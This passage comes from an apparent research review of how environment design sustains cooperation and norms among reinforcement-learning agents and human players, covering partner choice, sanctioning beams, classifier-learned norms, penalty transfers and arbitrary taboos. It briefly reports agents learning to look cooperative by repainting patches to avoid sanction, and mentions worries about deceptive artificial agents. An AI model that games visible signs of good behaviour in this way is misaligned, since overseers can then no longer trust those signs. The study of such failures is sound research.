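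The option to leave also helped the simulated populations escape universal defection, a state the students never reached. With 60 rounds, the students had less time to benefit from cooperators sorting into lasting pairs, and they often stayed with defectors.

Zhang and colleagues' model assumes that everyone leaves defectors immediately and that each player either always cooperates or always defects. In this model, universal defection is always stable, full cooperation is never stable, and a stable mixture of the two types exists if cooperating pairs last more than (b + c)²/(b − c)² rounds on average, where b is the benefit of cooperation and c is its cost. That threshold is 4 rounds in this game. Cooperating pairs would have lasted 6 rounds on average if no student had left a cooperator.

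With the experiment's numbers, the model's stable mixture contains 82% cooperators. The researchers attribute the lower observed figure of 56% to the students who stayed with defectors. Solving the same model for its tipping point gives about 18% cooperators. A population that starts above this moves towards the stable mixture, and one that starts below it ends in universal defection. If the benefit were only twice the cost, as in Rand and colleagues' game, cooperating pairs would have to last more than nine rounds for any cooperation to survive.

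### Competing to be chosen

Partner choice can also affect how generous people are. Roberts (1998), in *Competitive altruism*, argued that if individuals differ in generosity and can choose partners, they may try to outdo each other in giving. Barclay and Willer (2007), in *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*, tested this with a money game. According to *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, two people each gave between 0 and 10 dollars, and the experimenters doubled the gifts. A third person then joined one of the two for another game. In some conditions chance decided which one, and in another the third person chose.

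People gave more when a newcomer could choose between them, and newcomers chose the more generous person more often. Some people gave generously only to be chosen, and newcomers became more suspicious when this deception was more profitable. Dasgupta and Musolesi worried about the same kind of deception by artificial agents.

Competition to be chosen seems to depend on what the chosen person gains. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners in an experimental game* (2022) found that people invested no more when they could be chosen than when others only watched them. The paper notes that the chosen person received new money for the second game in Barclay and Willer's experiment, but might receive nothing in the 2022 experiment, because the chooser decided how much to send.

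Debove, André and Baumard (2015) observe in *Partner choice creates fairness in humans* that in earlier experiments on dividing money, people competing to be chosen became either too generous or too selfish for the division to be fair. The learning agents in the 2020 experiment could only cooperate or defect, so none could attract partners by offering more than other cooperators did. Where agents can vary a price or the amount of work they do, the same partner rule might lead those competing for partners to give away most of their gains from cooperating.

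### What carries over to learning agents

People cooperated from the start of these experiments at a level that the simulated agents took thousands of episodes to reach. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, students who could leave cooperated in more than half of their first ten rounds, although they knew nothing about their new partners. Russell and colleagues' agents learned to defect against strangers.

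This difference matters because the starting point can decide the outcome. The students began far above the tipping point of 18% in Zhang and colleagues' model. A population in which almost all learners had come to defect would be below it and, under the model's rules, would stay there. The simulated learners escape because they explore at random and can learn to retaliate, and the model includes neither behavior. The human experiments are therefore good evidence that partner choice can preserve cooperation, but they give little reason to expect that selfish learners will discover it.

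Another difficulty is that the volunteers may not have been purely selfish. Wang and colleagues' players knew which round was the last, so purely selfish players who expected the same of everyone else would have defected throughout. Yet most cooperated until shortly before the end. The late collapse suggests that many cooperated because they expected to benefit. They were also experienced, since the 108 players took part in an average of about 21 of the 94 games each. But cooperating until near the end makes sense only for players who expect enough others to cooperate, and some of those others may have cared about fairness or their partners' welfare. If so, they already had something like a cooperative reward, and the environment did not have to replace it.

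The human groups come close to meeting the test for a norm. Anyone could defect, and Jordan and colleagues found that defectors were more likely to start cooperating when more of their neighbours did. Defectors also lost partners they would otherwise have kept. The Harvard Crimson (2011) reported that, in Rand and colleagues' experiment, people who had refused to give were twice as eager to cooperate after being excluded. The experiments do not show that the groups learned the norm during the experiments, since people may have applied one they already had.

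Some details of a design may not carry over between people and machines. Son and colleagues' learners cooperated more on some networks than on others, but Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, found that the shape of a fixed network did not significantly affect how much groups of 24 people contributed.

A designer can increase cooperation among people by changing only their connections. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, ran experiments with 1,024 people in 64 networks and added simple programs to some of them. When these programs intervened in people's choice of partners, using only local information, cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. Most people in these experiments cooperated from the start. If learners start by defecting, a designer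 might first have to supply some cooperators, as Anastassacos, García and colleagues did when they made a fifth of their population follow a fixed cooperative strategy.

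## Public sanctions in shared-resource games

In the experiments described so far, a defector harmed particular partners, who could retaliate, leave or choose somebody else. In a fishery, a boat that takes too much leaves less for every other boat, and the others cannot escape the harm by refusing to deal with that boat. Economists call a fishery a common-pool resource, meaning that it is hard to keep anyone out and that whatever one user takes is lost to the rest. Since partner choice is of little use here, simulations usually let agents sanction each other, for example with a beam that briefly disables the agent it hits.

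### Harvesting apples that can run out

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, placed selfish learners on a grid scattered with apples. Each agent sees only the area around it, is free to move and harvest as it likes, and earns reward only from the apples it collects. It learns by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of estimates. Apples grow back at a rate that depends on how many others remain within two squares:

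| Apples left nearby | Chance of regrowing at each step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

An agent that strips a patch bare therefore destroys it for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. A lone agent has good reason to leave some apples, because it will collect whatever grows back, and a lone agent did learn to harvest sustainably. But if twelve agents share a patch equally, each can expect only a twelfth of the regrowth from the apples it leaves, and a rival may take those apples.

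The agents can also fire a "time-out beam", which removes any agent it hits for 25 steps. A hit doesn't directly change either agent's reward, but the target can't collect apples while it is away, and the shooter loses a little time chasing and aiming.

For roughly the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful. The agents started by wandering at random, found no benefit in the beam and stopped using it. As they became better at finding apples, they began to strip the map of apples about halfway through each episode. This left every agent worse off, and at the low point they were collecting less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random.

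The recovery began around episode 1,500. When apples were scarce, agents learned that hitting a rival left more for themselves, and they gradually began doing it when apples were plentiful too. The total harvest climbed back to slightly above its original level. Perolat and colleagues explain that the fighting left fewer agents harvesting at any moment. For example, if each of twelve agents were out of the game for 25 of every 100 steps, nine would be harvesting on average. In a control without the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended.

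The beam helped preserve the apples, but the agents had not learned a norm of restraint. They fired to remove competitors, so an agent near apples was at risk however many it had taken. Under the test set out earlier, a response is a sanction only if the target could have avoided it by complying with a norm. The firing did not meet that test because there was no norm to comply with.

The beam eased one social dilemma but created another, in which agents fired it more than was good for them as a group. The researchers compared groups with different numbers of agents that used the beam. Late in training, an agent earned more by using it whatever the others did, so in equilibrium every agent would use it. Yet the group's average return was highest when seven of its members did not use it.

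### Walls and inequality

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It learned to stay in a small part of the map, drive the others out and harvest the apples there without exhausting them. Within its territory, it had the same incentives as the lone agent. The other eleven depleted most of the rest of the map and earned less.

The researchers then gave every agent the beam again and varied the map. In one version, walls divided the apples into regions with a single entrance each. A second had similar walls, but apples grew more densely in one region. A third added two entrances to every region, and a fourth had no walls. Inequality was greatest where a single entrance made a region easy to guard. On the first map, the agent that learned earliest to keep others out gained an advantage that eventually faded. On the map with a richer region, the others never caught up.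 With extra entrances or no walls, learning this first brought no lasting advantage.

The experiment is a clear case of environment design because the designer changed only the layout, not the agents or their rewards. But the layout also determined which agents became rich. Total payoff can be misleading in such cases. Suppose twelve agents collect five apples each, 60 in all. If one then fences off a region and collects 45 while the other eleven drop to three each, the total rises to 78, although eleven agents are worse off. Perolat and colleagues therefore reported equality, sustainability and the amount of fighting alongside the total harvest.

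### Learning what the group punishes

In the apple game, nothing connected the beam to any standard of behaviour. Vinitsky and colleagues tried to connect the two without telling the agents what the standard was. Their method, the Classifier Norm Model, has three parts.

The first is a public record of every opportunity to sanction. The program registers an opportunity whenever one agent is in range to hit another, and counts firing as disapproval and holding fire as approval. Every agent receives the record, which includes what the potential shooter saw and did each time.

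The second part is a classifier, a neural network that each agent trains privately on this record. It takes one image of a scene and estimates how likely the group is to punish the agent in it. If agents have mostly fired at grey agents, the classifier gives a high probability when a grey agent comes into view.

The third part is a reward for enforcement. An agent receives a bonus for firing at another agent if its classifier gives the target at least a 50% chance of being punished. Otherwise, it receives a penalty twice as large for firing. It receives neither if it doesn't fire. The agent also sees the classifier's prediction when it chooses its next action.

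These parts can turn accidental patterns into rules. At first the agents fire mostly at random, but they happen to fire at some kinds of agent slightly more than others. The classifiers learn this pattern and the bonus encourages agents to repeat it, which makes it clearer to the classifiers. Meanwhile, agents learn to avoid whatever gets them hit.

### Choosing one colour of berry

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the method in two games. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents eat berries and can replant any patch as red, green or blue. A colour grows faster the more of the map it covers. If each colour covers a third of the map, every patch grows a third as fast as it would if all patches matched. Half the agents get 2 for a red berry, the other half get 2 for a green berry, and all other berries give 1. The table shows what each type of agent would earn from a given share of the harvest, assuming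 that agents eat whatever colours they find. Earnings are scaled so that an all-blue map gives 1.

| Patches on the map | Agents that prefer red | Agents that prefer green |
|---|---|---|
| All red | 2 | 1 |
| All green | 1 | 2 |
| All blue | 1 | 1 |
| A third of each | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Any single colour is better for everyone than an even mixture. But the agents prefer different colours, and each would rather eat while others plant. Similarly, in the second game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, apples grow well only if agents concentrate on clearing one of two kinds of pollution, and each agent gains by leaving the cleaning to others.

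The first hit from the beam freezes an agent for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts removes the agent for another 25 steps and takes away 10 points, the value of ten ordinary berries. The classifier's input is a single image, which doesn't show what an agent did earlier, so the program colours each agent by the last work it did and eventually turns it grey if it only eats.

The researchers ran the first game 20 times and the second 10 times, and compared their method with ordinary learners that had neither the classifier's prediction nor the bonus. In the first game, the leading berry colour covered more than half of the map on average with the full method, and the agents earned more than the ordinary learners. These earnings account for points lost to punishment but exclude the enforcement bonus. In the second game, the agents also earned more than the ordinary learners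 and were more successful at concentrating on one kind of pollution.

The agents fired about as often as the ordinary learners in the berry game, and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from whom they hit rather than from an end to fighting. In the berry game, agents that planted the dominant colour were less likely to be hit than those that planted its main rival or had only been eating.

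This is stronger evidence of a norm than the apple game provides. Breaking the pattern brought more punishment than following it, and agents of the same design settled on different colours in different runs, which suggests that they were adapting to each other. In some runs they settled on blue, although the table shows that if they had all moved to red, none would have lost reward and half would have doubled theirs. But the others would have punished any agent that started the move by planting red. The researchers accept that in some games the method might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

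### How much the result depends on the design

In the cleaning game, the researchers altered one part of the method at a time. Agents that learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves earned less than agents with the public record, but still more than the ordinary learners.

Stopping the classifiers from learning partway through training mattered more. When they went on learning, earnings rose sharply at first and then declined. One possible reason is that once punishment has stopped an offence, the classifiers get no new examples of it, so they can stop classifying it as an offence and the behaviour can return. Another is that agents still punished by accident after most of them had begun to cooperate, so the classifiers learned to classify cooperation as punishable. Freezing the classifiers avoided both problems, but agents with frozen classifiers cannot revise their idea of what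 the group disapproves of if circumstances change.

The colours also became misleading once nearly all the patches matched, because little planting remained and hard-working agents turned grey like free riders. In an early version of the berry game, agents rapidly repainted patches to avoid turning grey. The designers then changed the rule so that agents turned grey less often as one colour took over. The agents had learned to look cooperative, which is a risk whenever sanctions depend on a visible sign of good behaviour.

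### Does the motive to punish belong to the environment?

The public record, the beam and the colours are all rules of the environment, which a platform could set without changing anyone's software. The enforcement bonus, however, is a term in each agent's own reward. It isn't a shared cooperative reward, since it doesn't depend on anybody's welfare, and it doesn't require access to other agents' rewards. But it does mean that Vinitsky and colleagues' agents were not purely selfish learners, so by the definitions used here their result does not count as environment design alone.

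An owner would also have a reason to leave the bonus out. An agent without it would still learn to avoid punishment, because being hit reduces its reward, and it could spend its time eating while others enforced the rules. Nobody could identify this second-order free rider, because the classifiers judge agents by their colour, which doesn't show whether they have punished anyone. If enough owners did the same, the population would resemble the ordinary learners, which had the beam and the colours but earned less.

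In the cleaning game, each approved hit earned a bonus of 1 point, as much as an apple. In the berry game, the bonus was only 0.2, compared with 1 or 2 points for a berry. When the researchers set both the bonus and the penalty in the cleaning game to 0.9, the agents earned slightly less, though still more than the ordinary learners.

The comparison removed the classifier's prediction and the bonus together, so it leaves open whether purely selfish agents could benefit from the prediction alone. Predicting what the group will punish is useful to an agent that only wants to avoid punishment. A platform could train one classifier on the public record and publish its predictions, which would fully count as environment design. The predictions would help agents comply with norms but give them no reason to enforce them. The platform would have to reward agents for punishing violations to give them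 that reason.

### Paying agents to punish

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025) studied partner choice, reputation and two kinds of punishment in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In direct punishment, a player punishes the partner that defected against it. In third-party punishment, an agent outside the game punishes the defector. In either case, a selfish agent has little reason to punish at a loss unless it benefits later.

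Members of a group that shares a resource have even less reason to accept a loss to punish others, because each member receives only a small share of the benefit. *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien) uses a game in which each agent may contribute 1 point. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the agents, including those that gave nothing. In a group of 64, one contribution is worth 2/64, or about 0.03 points, to each member. An agent that spends 1 point to turn a defector into a permanent contributor needs 32 rounds to recover that point. The rest of the group gains just as much without spending anything on punishment.

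Schmid and colleagues solved this problem by letting the agent that imposes a penalty collect it. In each round, an agent decides whether to contribute and may name one action to penalise, either contributing or defecting. The program pairs agents at random, and if an agent's partner has taken the named action, the penalty passes from the partner to the agent that named it. The agents are ordinary selfish Q-learners, and the transfer is part of the rules, so this is environment design.

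Penalties worked well by the usual measure, how much agents cooperate. In groups of 32, 64 and 128, more than 90% of agents learned to contribute with penalties, whereas cooperation was low and unstable without them. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, learners with penalties reached full cooperation after about 500 rounds.

The rule pays for penalising any action, however, and in a cooperative group there are far more contributors to penalise than defectors. Schmid and colleagues counted what agents were doing in groups of 64 with a penalty of 160 points. On average, about 50 contributed and penalised defectors. Another ten or so contributed but penalised other contributors, and about four defected and penalised contributors. If we assume that agents kept to these roles, we can work out roughly what each would have earned per round:

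| What the agent does | Number of agents | From the shared fund, less any contribution | Penalties received | Penalties paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes and penalises defectors | 50 | 0.9 | 10.2 | 35.6 | −24.5 |
| Contributes and penalises contributors | 10 | 0.9 | 149.8 | 33.0 | 117.7 |
| Defects and penalises contributors | 4 | 1.9 | 152.4 | 127.0 | 27.3 |

Penalties only move points between agents, so the group earns about 0.94 points per member, close to the maximum of 1. But the 50 agents that both contribute and uphold contribution lose about 25 points a round. They would have done better in a group where everyone defected and nobody was penalized, because each would have earned 0. The design therefore badly fails the weak claim, that agents should not severely hinder one another.

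It is also unclear whether this pattern would last. An agent that penalised contributors instead of defectors would receive about 150 points a round instead of 10, so most of the population was missing a large gain. A plausible reason is that penalising defectors was profitable early on, when many agents defected, and that the agents had almost stopped exploring by the time it became unprofitable. The researchers offer a similar explanation for the two-player game, where the agents settled on cooperation even though it was not a stable equilibrium.

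Fixing this by rewarding agents only for penalising defectors would require an authority to define defection and check each case, as a system of direct fines would.

### Agents that enforce different norms

Defining defection is harder still when there is more than one way to cooperate. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied what happens when owners train their agents separately and the agents meet only afterwards. One of their games has two ways to cooperate, B and S:

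| | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses B | 4 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Player 1 chooses S | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |

Both players want to match, and neither gains by switching away from a match. Option B gives the higher total, 5 instead of 4. Option S is better for the worse-off player, who gets 2 instead of 1. The players could also toss a coin to choose between them, for average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. This gives the highest product of the two payoffs, another standard measure of a fair bargain. Stastny and colleagues call a conflict between such principles normative disagreement. If player 1's owner trains for the highest total and player 2's owner trains for equality, player 1 chooses B, player 2 chooses S, and both get nothing.

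Agents can end up in this position without principles of fairness. One learning method in the study, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, makes each agent take account of how its behaviour will change what the other learns. Pairs that trained together with this method learned to match, but different pairs settled on different options. Agents from different pairs often failed to match when put together. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one obvious form of cooperation, such agents still cooperated.

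Disagreement does more damage when agents can punish. Stastny and colleagues also tested a method that resembles Tit-for-Tat. Each agent learns a cooperative plan that serves a chosen principle and a second plan that minimises the other player's reward, and it switches to the second when it detects a departure from the first. In the test game, two players collect coins on a grid. They can take some coins only together, and these always benefit one player more. The other player can take certain coins alone. An agent trained for the highest total reward aims only for the joint coins. If the other agent is trained to limit inequality, its plan has the disadvantaged player take some coins alone, which the first agent treats as defection and punishes.

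The table gives scores for this game. A score of 0 means cooperation broke down completely, and 1 is the best result under at least one of the principles. "Flexible" agents accept either principle.

| First player | Second player: highest total | Second player: less inequality | Second player: flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
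| Flexible | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The score fell to 0.12 when the first player wanted the highest total and the second wanted less inequality, but it was 0.92 with the principles reversed. This is probably because only the first combination leads to punishment. In that case, the disadvantaged player expects extra coins, and its partner punishes it for taking them. With the principles reversed, the favoured player would allow the other player to take extra coins, but the other player never does. If so, disagreement about fairness is most damaging when agents claim more than their partners think they deserve.

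Vinitsky and colleagues' public record can be seen as a way to avoid this problem, since all the agents learn what to punish from the same events. It would offer less protection to populations that trained apart. If one population had settled on red berries and another on green before they met, their classifiers would already be frozen, and each would probably start by punishing the other for planting the wrong colour.

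### Flexible agents and stubborn owners

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose the flexible agent, which they call norm-adaptive, in the last row and column of the table. It starts with one principle from a list. If the other player seems to be following a different one, it draws again instead of punishing. It punishes only behaviour it classifies as real defection. In the game with options B and S, two flexible agents that each redraw at random after every mismatch would lose only one round on average before matching. In the coin game, making the second player flexible raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69, and making the first player flexible raised it to 0.91.

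A flexible agent can be exploited, however. If it accepts either option and meets an agent that accepts only one, it always ends up with the other agent's choice. Each owner then has to decide whether to deploy a flexible agent or a stubborn one. Ignoring the few rounds before the agents match, the payoffs are:

| | Player 2 is flexible | Player 2 insists on S |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 is flexible | 3 and 1.5 | 2 and 2 |
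| Player 1 insists on B | 4 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

This is a game of chicken, in which each owner does best by being stubborn if the other is flexible and flexible if the other is stubborn. The owners now have the disagreement their agents had, much as they faced the Prisoner's Dilemma themselves when they could choose whether to include a fairness term in their agents' rewards.

Stastny and colleagues argue that no choice of agent removes this trade-off completely. If player 1's agent enforces B in a way that makes B an equilibrium, player 2 cannot gain by following another norm against it, and so earns at most 1. Similarly, player 1 earns at most 2 against an agent that enforces S. When two agents that refuse to be exploited enforce different norms, player 1 can therefore earn at most 2 and player 2 at most 1, and in practice both may earn nothing. An agent that reliably does better than this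 against every kind of partner must be exploitable by some of them.

The Tit-for-Tat method, with or without flexibility, also requires each agent to know the other's rewards, both during training and after deployment. If the agents have different owners, the owners may refuse to reveal these rewards or may misreport them to get a better bargain. Flexibility is a property of the agent, so an environment designer cannot impose it.

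A designer could instead toss the coin in public. In the game with options B and S, an agent that expects its partner to follow the coin does best to follow it too, because a mismatch gives neither player any reward. The signal is enough because the players already want to match, as with the traffic lights described earlier. Following the coin would give players 1 and 2 average rewards of 3 and 1.5, without sanctions or knowledge of each other's rewards. Player 2's owner might still object that always choosing S would have given both players 2. If the designer announced S instead, player 1's owner would object that player 1 got 2 rather than an average of 3.

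## Useful and arbitrary taboos among foraging agents

A community can publicly announce which acts are forbidden and leave its members to punish offenders. In medieval Iceland, an official called the lawspeaker declared the law, but there were no public enforcers. Citizens had to shun outlaws and could take their property. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) simulated a similar arrangement in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. The game's rules determined what was taboo, and selfish agents had to learn how to enforce it. The researchers then added a taboo on something harmless, and for part of the training the agents earned more with it than without it.

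### The berry game

Each population has 12 agents, and the program draws eight at random for each episode of 1,000 steps. The agents move around a small grid, see only the area near them, and eat berries of 24 colours. A berry is worth 4 points, and berries grow back so readily that agents have little reason to compete for them. Pink berries are poisonous. Eating one has no effect for 100 steps, but after that each berry the agent eats is worth only 1 point.

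Agents can also fire a beam at each other. When an agent eats a taboo berry, the game marks it by changing its colour in the eyes of the others, though it cannot see the mark itself. An agent that hits a marked agent collects the points its target loses, and the mark disappears. After subtracting the 20 points that a hit costs the shooter, the payoffs are:

| Target | Shooter | Target's loss | Whole group |
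|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

Firing therefore pays only if more than four out of seven hits land on marked agents.

Köster and colleagues compared three conditions: no taboo, a taboo on pink berries, and a taboo on pink berries plus one harmless colour. They trained 15 separate populations in each taboo condition.

An agent that eats a pink berry harms only itself, so this game, unlike most of those discussed so far, is not a social dilemma. A selfish agent that understood the berries were poisonous would avoid them even without the taboo, but the taboo helps agents learn what is good for them.

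### Bringing a delayed harm forward

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, because by the time it took effect, an agent had eaten many other berries and could not tell which one was responsible. The learning method also used sequences of 100 steps, so a pink berry and its first effects never fell within the same sequence, which probably made this credit assignment problem harder. The agents' failure was not due to ignoring the future, since the method discounted rewards by only 1% per step, and a loss 100 steps away still counted for 37% of its size.

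A taboo on pink berries replaces this distant loss with a much earlier one. An agent that is hit immediately loses 35 points, about as much as the poison takes from 12 later berries. With the taboo, agents soon spent less time poisoned. After the initial learning, the group also earned more than groups without a taboo, even after subtracting the points lost to punishment. Each hit on a marked agent lowers the group's total by 20 points, which the group recovers if the hit keeps the target from eating about seven berries at the reduced value.

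### Why a pointless taboo helped

Adding a taboo on a harmless colour eventually reduced the time agents spent poisoned, even though they lost points for eating berries that did no damage. At first, agents with two taboos ate more taboo berries and punished each other more than agents with one. Both numbers later fell faster than in populations with one taboo, and the agents with two taboos eventually ate fewer taboo berries in total, even though twice as many colours were taboo.

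Köster and colleagues divided the training into ten equal periods. The group's total reward was significantly higher with the second taboo in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, and the differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after correction for the ten comparisons. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, suggests that the advantage may have faded because enforcing a rule with no material function reduces the agents' reward.

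The researchers attribute the advantage to the extra practice at enforcement that a second taboo provides. Enforcing a taboo means spotting a marked agent, chasing it and hitting it. These skills are the same whatever the target ate, so practising them on the second taboo also makes agents better at enforcing the useful one. Complying, by contrast, requires learning to recognise a particular colour of berry.

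To estimate roughly how much more practice they get, suppose all 24 colours are equally common and agents eat whatever they find. An agent that has eaten ten berries since it was last hit then has a 35% chance of being marked if there is one taboo and a 58% chance if there are two. Firing breaks even when the target has a 57% chance of being marked, so with two taboos even an agent that fires indiscriminately at such targets roughly breaks even.

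The earlier version also reports that some populations with one taboo learned to spare unmarked agents but later went back to hitting them, while no population with two taboos did. The researchers then varied the number of players from six to ten, the number of berry colours from 16 to 28, and the delay before the poison took effect from 50 to 150 steps. The second taboo tended to help more when the game was crowded or the poison was harder to identify, but the pattern was irregular. For example, the benefit was largest with eight players rather than ten. A designer therefore could not assume that a pointless rule would help in a new game.

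### Enforcement comes before compliance

In the conditions with taboos, agents first learned to stop hitting unmarked agents. They then hit marked agents more often, and they began to avoid taboo berries only after that.

The payoffs help explain this order. If others punish an agent with probability q for eating the harmless taboo berry, the berry is worth 4 − 35q on average, so the agent gains from eating it until others punish about one offense in nine. Early hits are also poor evidence about which berries to avoid, because agents fire almost at random and the target cannot see whether it is marked. Once agents aim mostly at offenders, a hit becomes a fairly reliable sign that the target has recently eaten something taboo.

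Köster and colleagues tested what individual agents had learned by copying them at 20 points during training and placing each copy in a room with only one berry or one marked agent. The copy had 30 steps to eat the berry or fire at the agent, and did not learn during the test. Agents trained without a taboo kept approaching pink berries, while agents from both taboo conditions learned to avoid them. Agents trained with two taboos also avoided the harmless taboo colour. Compared with agents trained with one taboo, they avoided pink berries more and fired more readily at the marked agent.

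Early enforcement also correlated with later compliance. In populations with one taboo, the faster agents fired at a marked agent in the first fifth of training, the less likely they were to approach pink berries in the second fifth, with a correlation of −0.86. With two taboos, the correlation was only −0.46 and not statistically significant. These populations all enforced the taboos fairly well early on, so they differed less from one another.

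Such correlations could arise because some populations learn everything faster. The comparison between the taboo conditions is stronger evidence because they differed only by one extra taboo colour. Adding it led to more punishment early on and less poisoning later. A more direct test would place some untrained agents among skilled enforcers and others among agents that never fire.

### What the designers fixed and what the agents learned

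The designers chose the taboo colours and the payoffs for firing the beam. The game marked every offender automatically and without error. The agents started with random actions and no concept of a rule or a punishment. From raw images, they learned to find food, recognise and hit marked agents, spare the others, and avoid the taboo colours. They learned to enforce and obey the norm but did not choose its content. The agents that Vinitsky and colleagues trained, by contrast, had to work out from past sanctions what counted as an offence.

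The reward for punishing is taken from what the target loses, as in Schmid and colleagues' game, so a platform could impose it without changing anyone's software. But agents here gain only from punishing offenders, so the platform would also have to detect every offence.

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) criticise models of this kind, including the berry game, because their results can depend heavily on payoffs that the modeller has to choose. In the berry game, if a shooter received less than 20 points for hitting a marked agent, firing would always lose points, and selfish agents would have no direct reason to enforce either taboo. Leibo and Köster worked on both the berry game paper and this critique.

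Avoiding taboo berries meets the test for a norm. Agents are free to eat any berry, but they learn to avoid the taboo ones and mostly keep doing so. An agent that eats a taboo berry loses 35 points when others hit it, and they would have had reason to spare it if it had complied. The harmless taboo colour is the clearest evidence that agents comply because of what others do, since the berry itself gives them no reason to avoid it. The agents would presumably have enforced a taboo on any other colour just as readily.

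The beam is also the only way these agents can seriously harm each other. They soon stop using it when there is no taboo, but a taboo keeps them punishing each other while they learn. The taboo therefore raised the group's total reward partly by giving agents a reason to hurt one another. Köster and colleagues measured the group's total, which does not show whether a few slow learners bore most of the losses.

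### Arbitrary rules as evidence of enforcement

In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2019), Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield had earlier proposed a different benefit of pointless rules. They considered agents that know the rules but not whether others will enforce them. They called a rule important if obeying it directly benefits somebody else, and silly if it does not, as with a dress code. By this definition the taboo on pink berries is silly, because it protects only the eater, although Köster and colleagues call it important because it affects welfare.

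In the 2019 model, each interaction involves an outsider who is tempted to break a randomly drawn rule and two group members, one a potential victim and the other a bystander. Some members always punish violations when they are bystanders, and the rest never do. Punishers lose a small amount, c, in each interaction to signal that they punish, and the outsider obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim's payoff is 0 either way.

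Members do not know what share of the group are punishers, but they update their estimate after every interaction. They can leave at any time for a payoff of 0. If signalling is free, staying is worthwhile when more than half the group are punishers.

Silly rules let members observe enforcement without risking anything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that interactions under silly rules add to the important ones rather than replace them. If nine interactions in ten involve silly rules, a member makes ten observations for every one in which it could lose something. The researchers prove that when signalling is free and almost all interactions involve silly rules, members do nearly as well as if they knew the true share of punishers. In the proof, a member watches for a while before deciding whether to stay. If 99% of interactions involve silly rules, it watches 10, of which 0.1 on average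 are important. If 99.99% do, it watches 100, of which 0.01 on average are important.

The researchers also simulated groups of 100 members in three situations:

| What members believe | Actual share of punishers | Effect of having many silly rules |
|---|---|---|
| Confident that about 60% punish | 60% | Groups lose more members and collapse more often as signalling costs rise |
| Unsure, with a best guess of 60% | 60% | If signalling is cheap, more groups survive |
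| Unsure, with a best guess of 60% | 40% | If signalling is cheap, groups collapse sooner, which spares members further losses |

Unsure members start with the equivalent of two observations. If the first bystander they meet is not a punisher, their estimate of the share of punishers falls from 60% to 40%, and they may leave a group that is worth staying in. Confident members start with the equivalent of 50 observations, so the same experience lowers their estimate only to 59%. When nine in ten interactions involved silly rules and signalling reduced payoffs only slightly, about 75% of the groups with unsure members and 60% punishers lasted for 250 important interactions per member, with an average of 50 members remaining.

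A punisher loses c each time it signals, which limits how many silly rules a group can sustain. With 60% punishers, a victim under an important rule gains 0.2 on average. Each member is the victim half the time, so an important interaction is worth 0.1 to it. If nine interactions in ten involve silly rules, a punisher signals ten times for every important interaction, so c has to be below 0.01 for it to gain from membership. If 19 in 20 do, c has to be below 0.005. In the simulations with confident members, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly when c was 0.02, while those with the fewest kept their members. Since only punishers lose anything by signalling, they have the most reason to leave, and when they leave, the group becomes less valuable to everyone else.

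The theory also assumes that punishers enforce all rules equally. If a group enforced its dress code strictly but ignored theft, a newcomer who judged it by the dress code would wrongly expect it to punish theft.

### Judging a rule by its content

An observer watching agents in the berry game could not tell which taboo was useful, because the agents avoid berries of both taboo colours and punish any agent that eats either. To find out, the observer would have to lift one taboo at a time and see what happened to the agents that ate that berry.

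It can also be hard to tell from the content of a human custom whether it is useful. Some Latin American groups add a handful of ash when they cook maize, and can usually give no reason except tradition. The ash looks pointless, but it helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a disease that can be fatal. Among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, which they keep warm in smoke and fit only with dark feathers. These rules seem practical, but ethnographers counted 402 arrows carried on nine hunting trips, of which the men used nine. The group still mocks the one man who makes longer arrows with bright feathers.

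Because arbitrary rules cannot be deduced from a purpose, Li and colleagues built their 2026 test of AI agents on them.

Useless norms can also arise without a designer choosing them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, simulated agents that assume others share a set of norms and infer those norms from behaviour. Three agents that started without established norms converged on a shared set, but many of the norms served no purpose. No agent punished violations, but each had a built-in aversion to breaking norms it believed in, which the researchers think helped useless norms survive. In another experiment, learners inferred a ban on moving when a river was more than 55% polluted, apparently because others cleaned the river so regularly that pollution never got that high.

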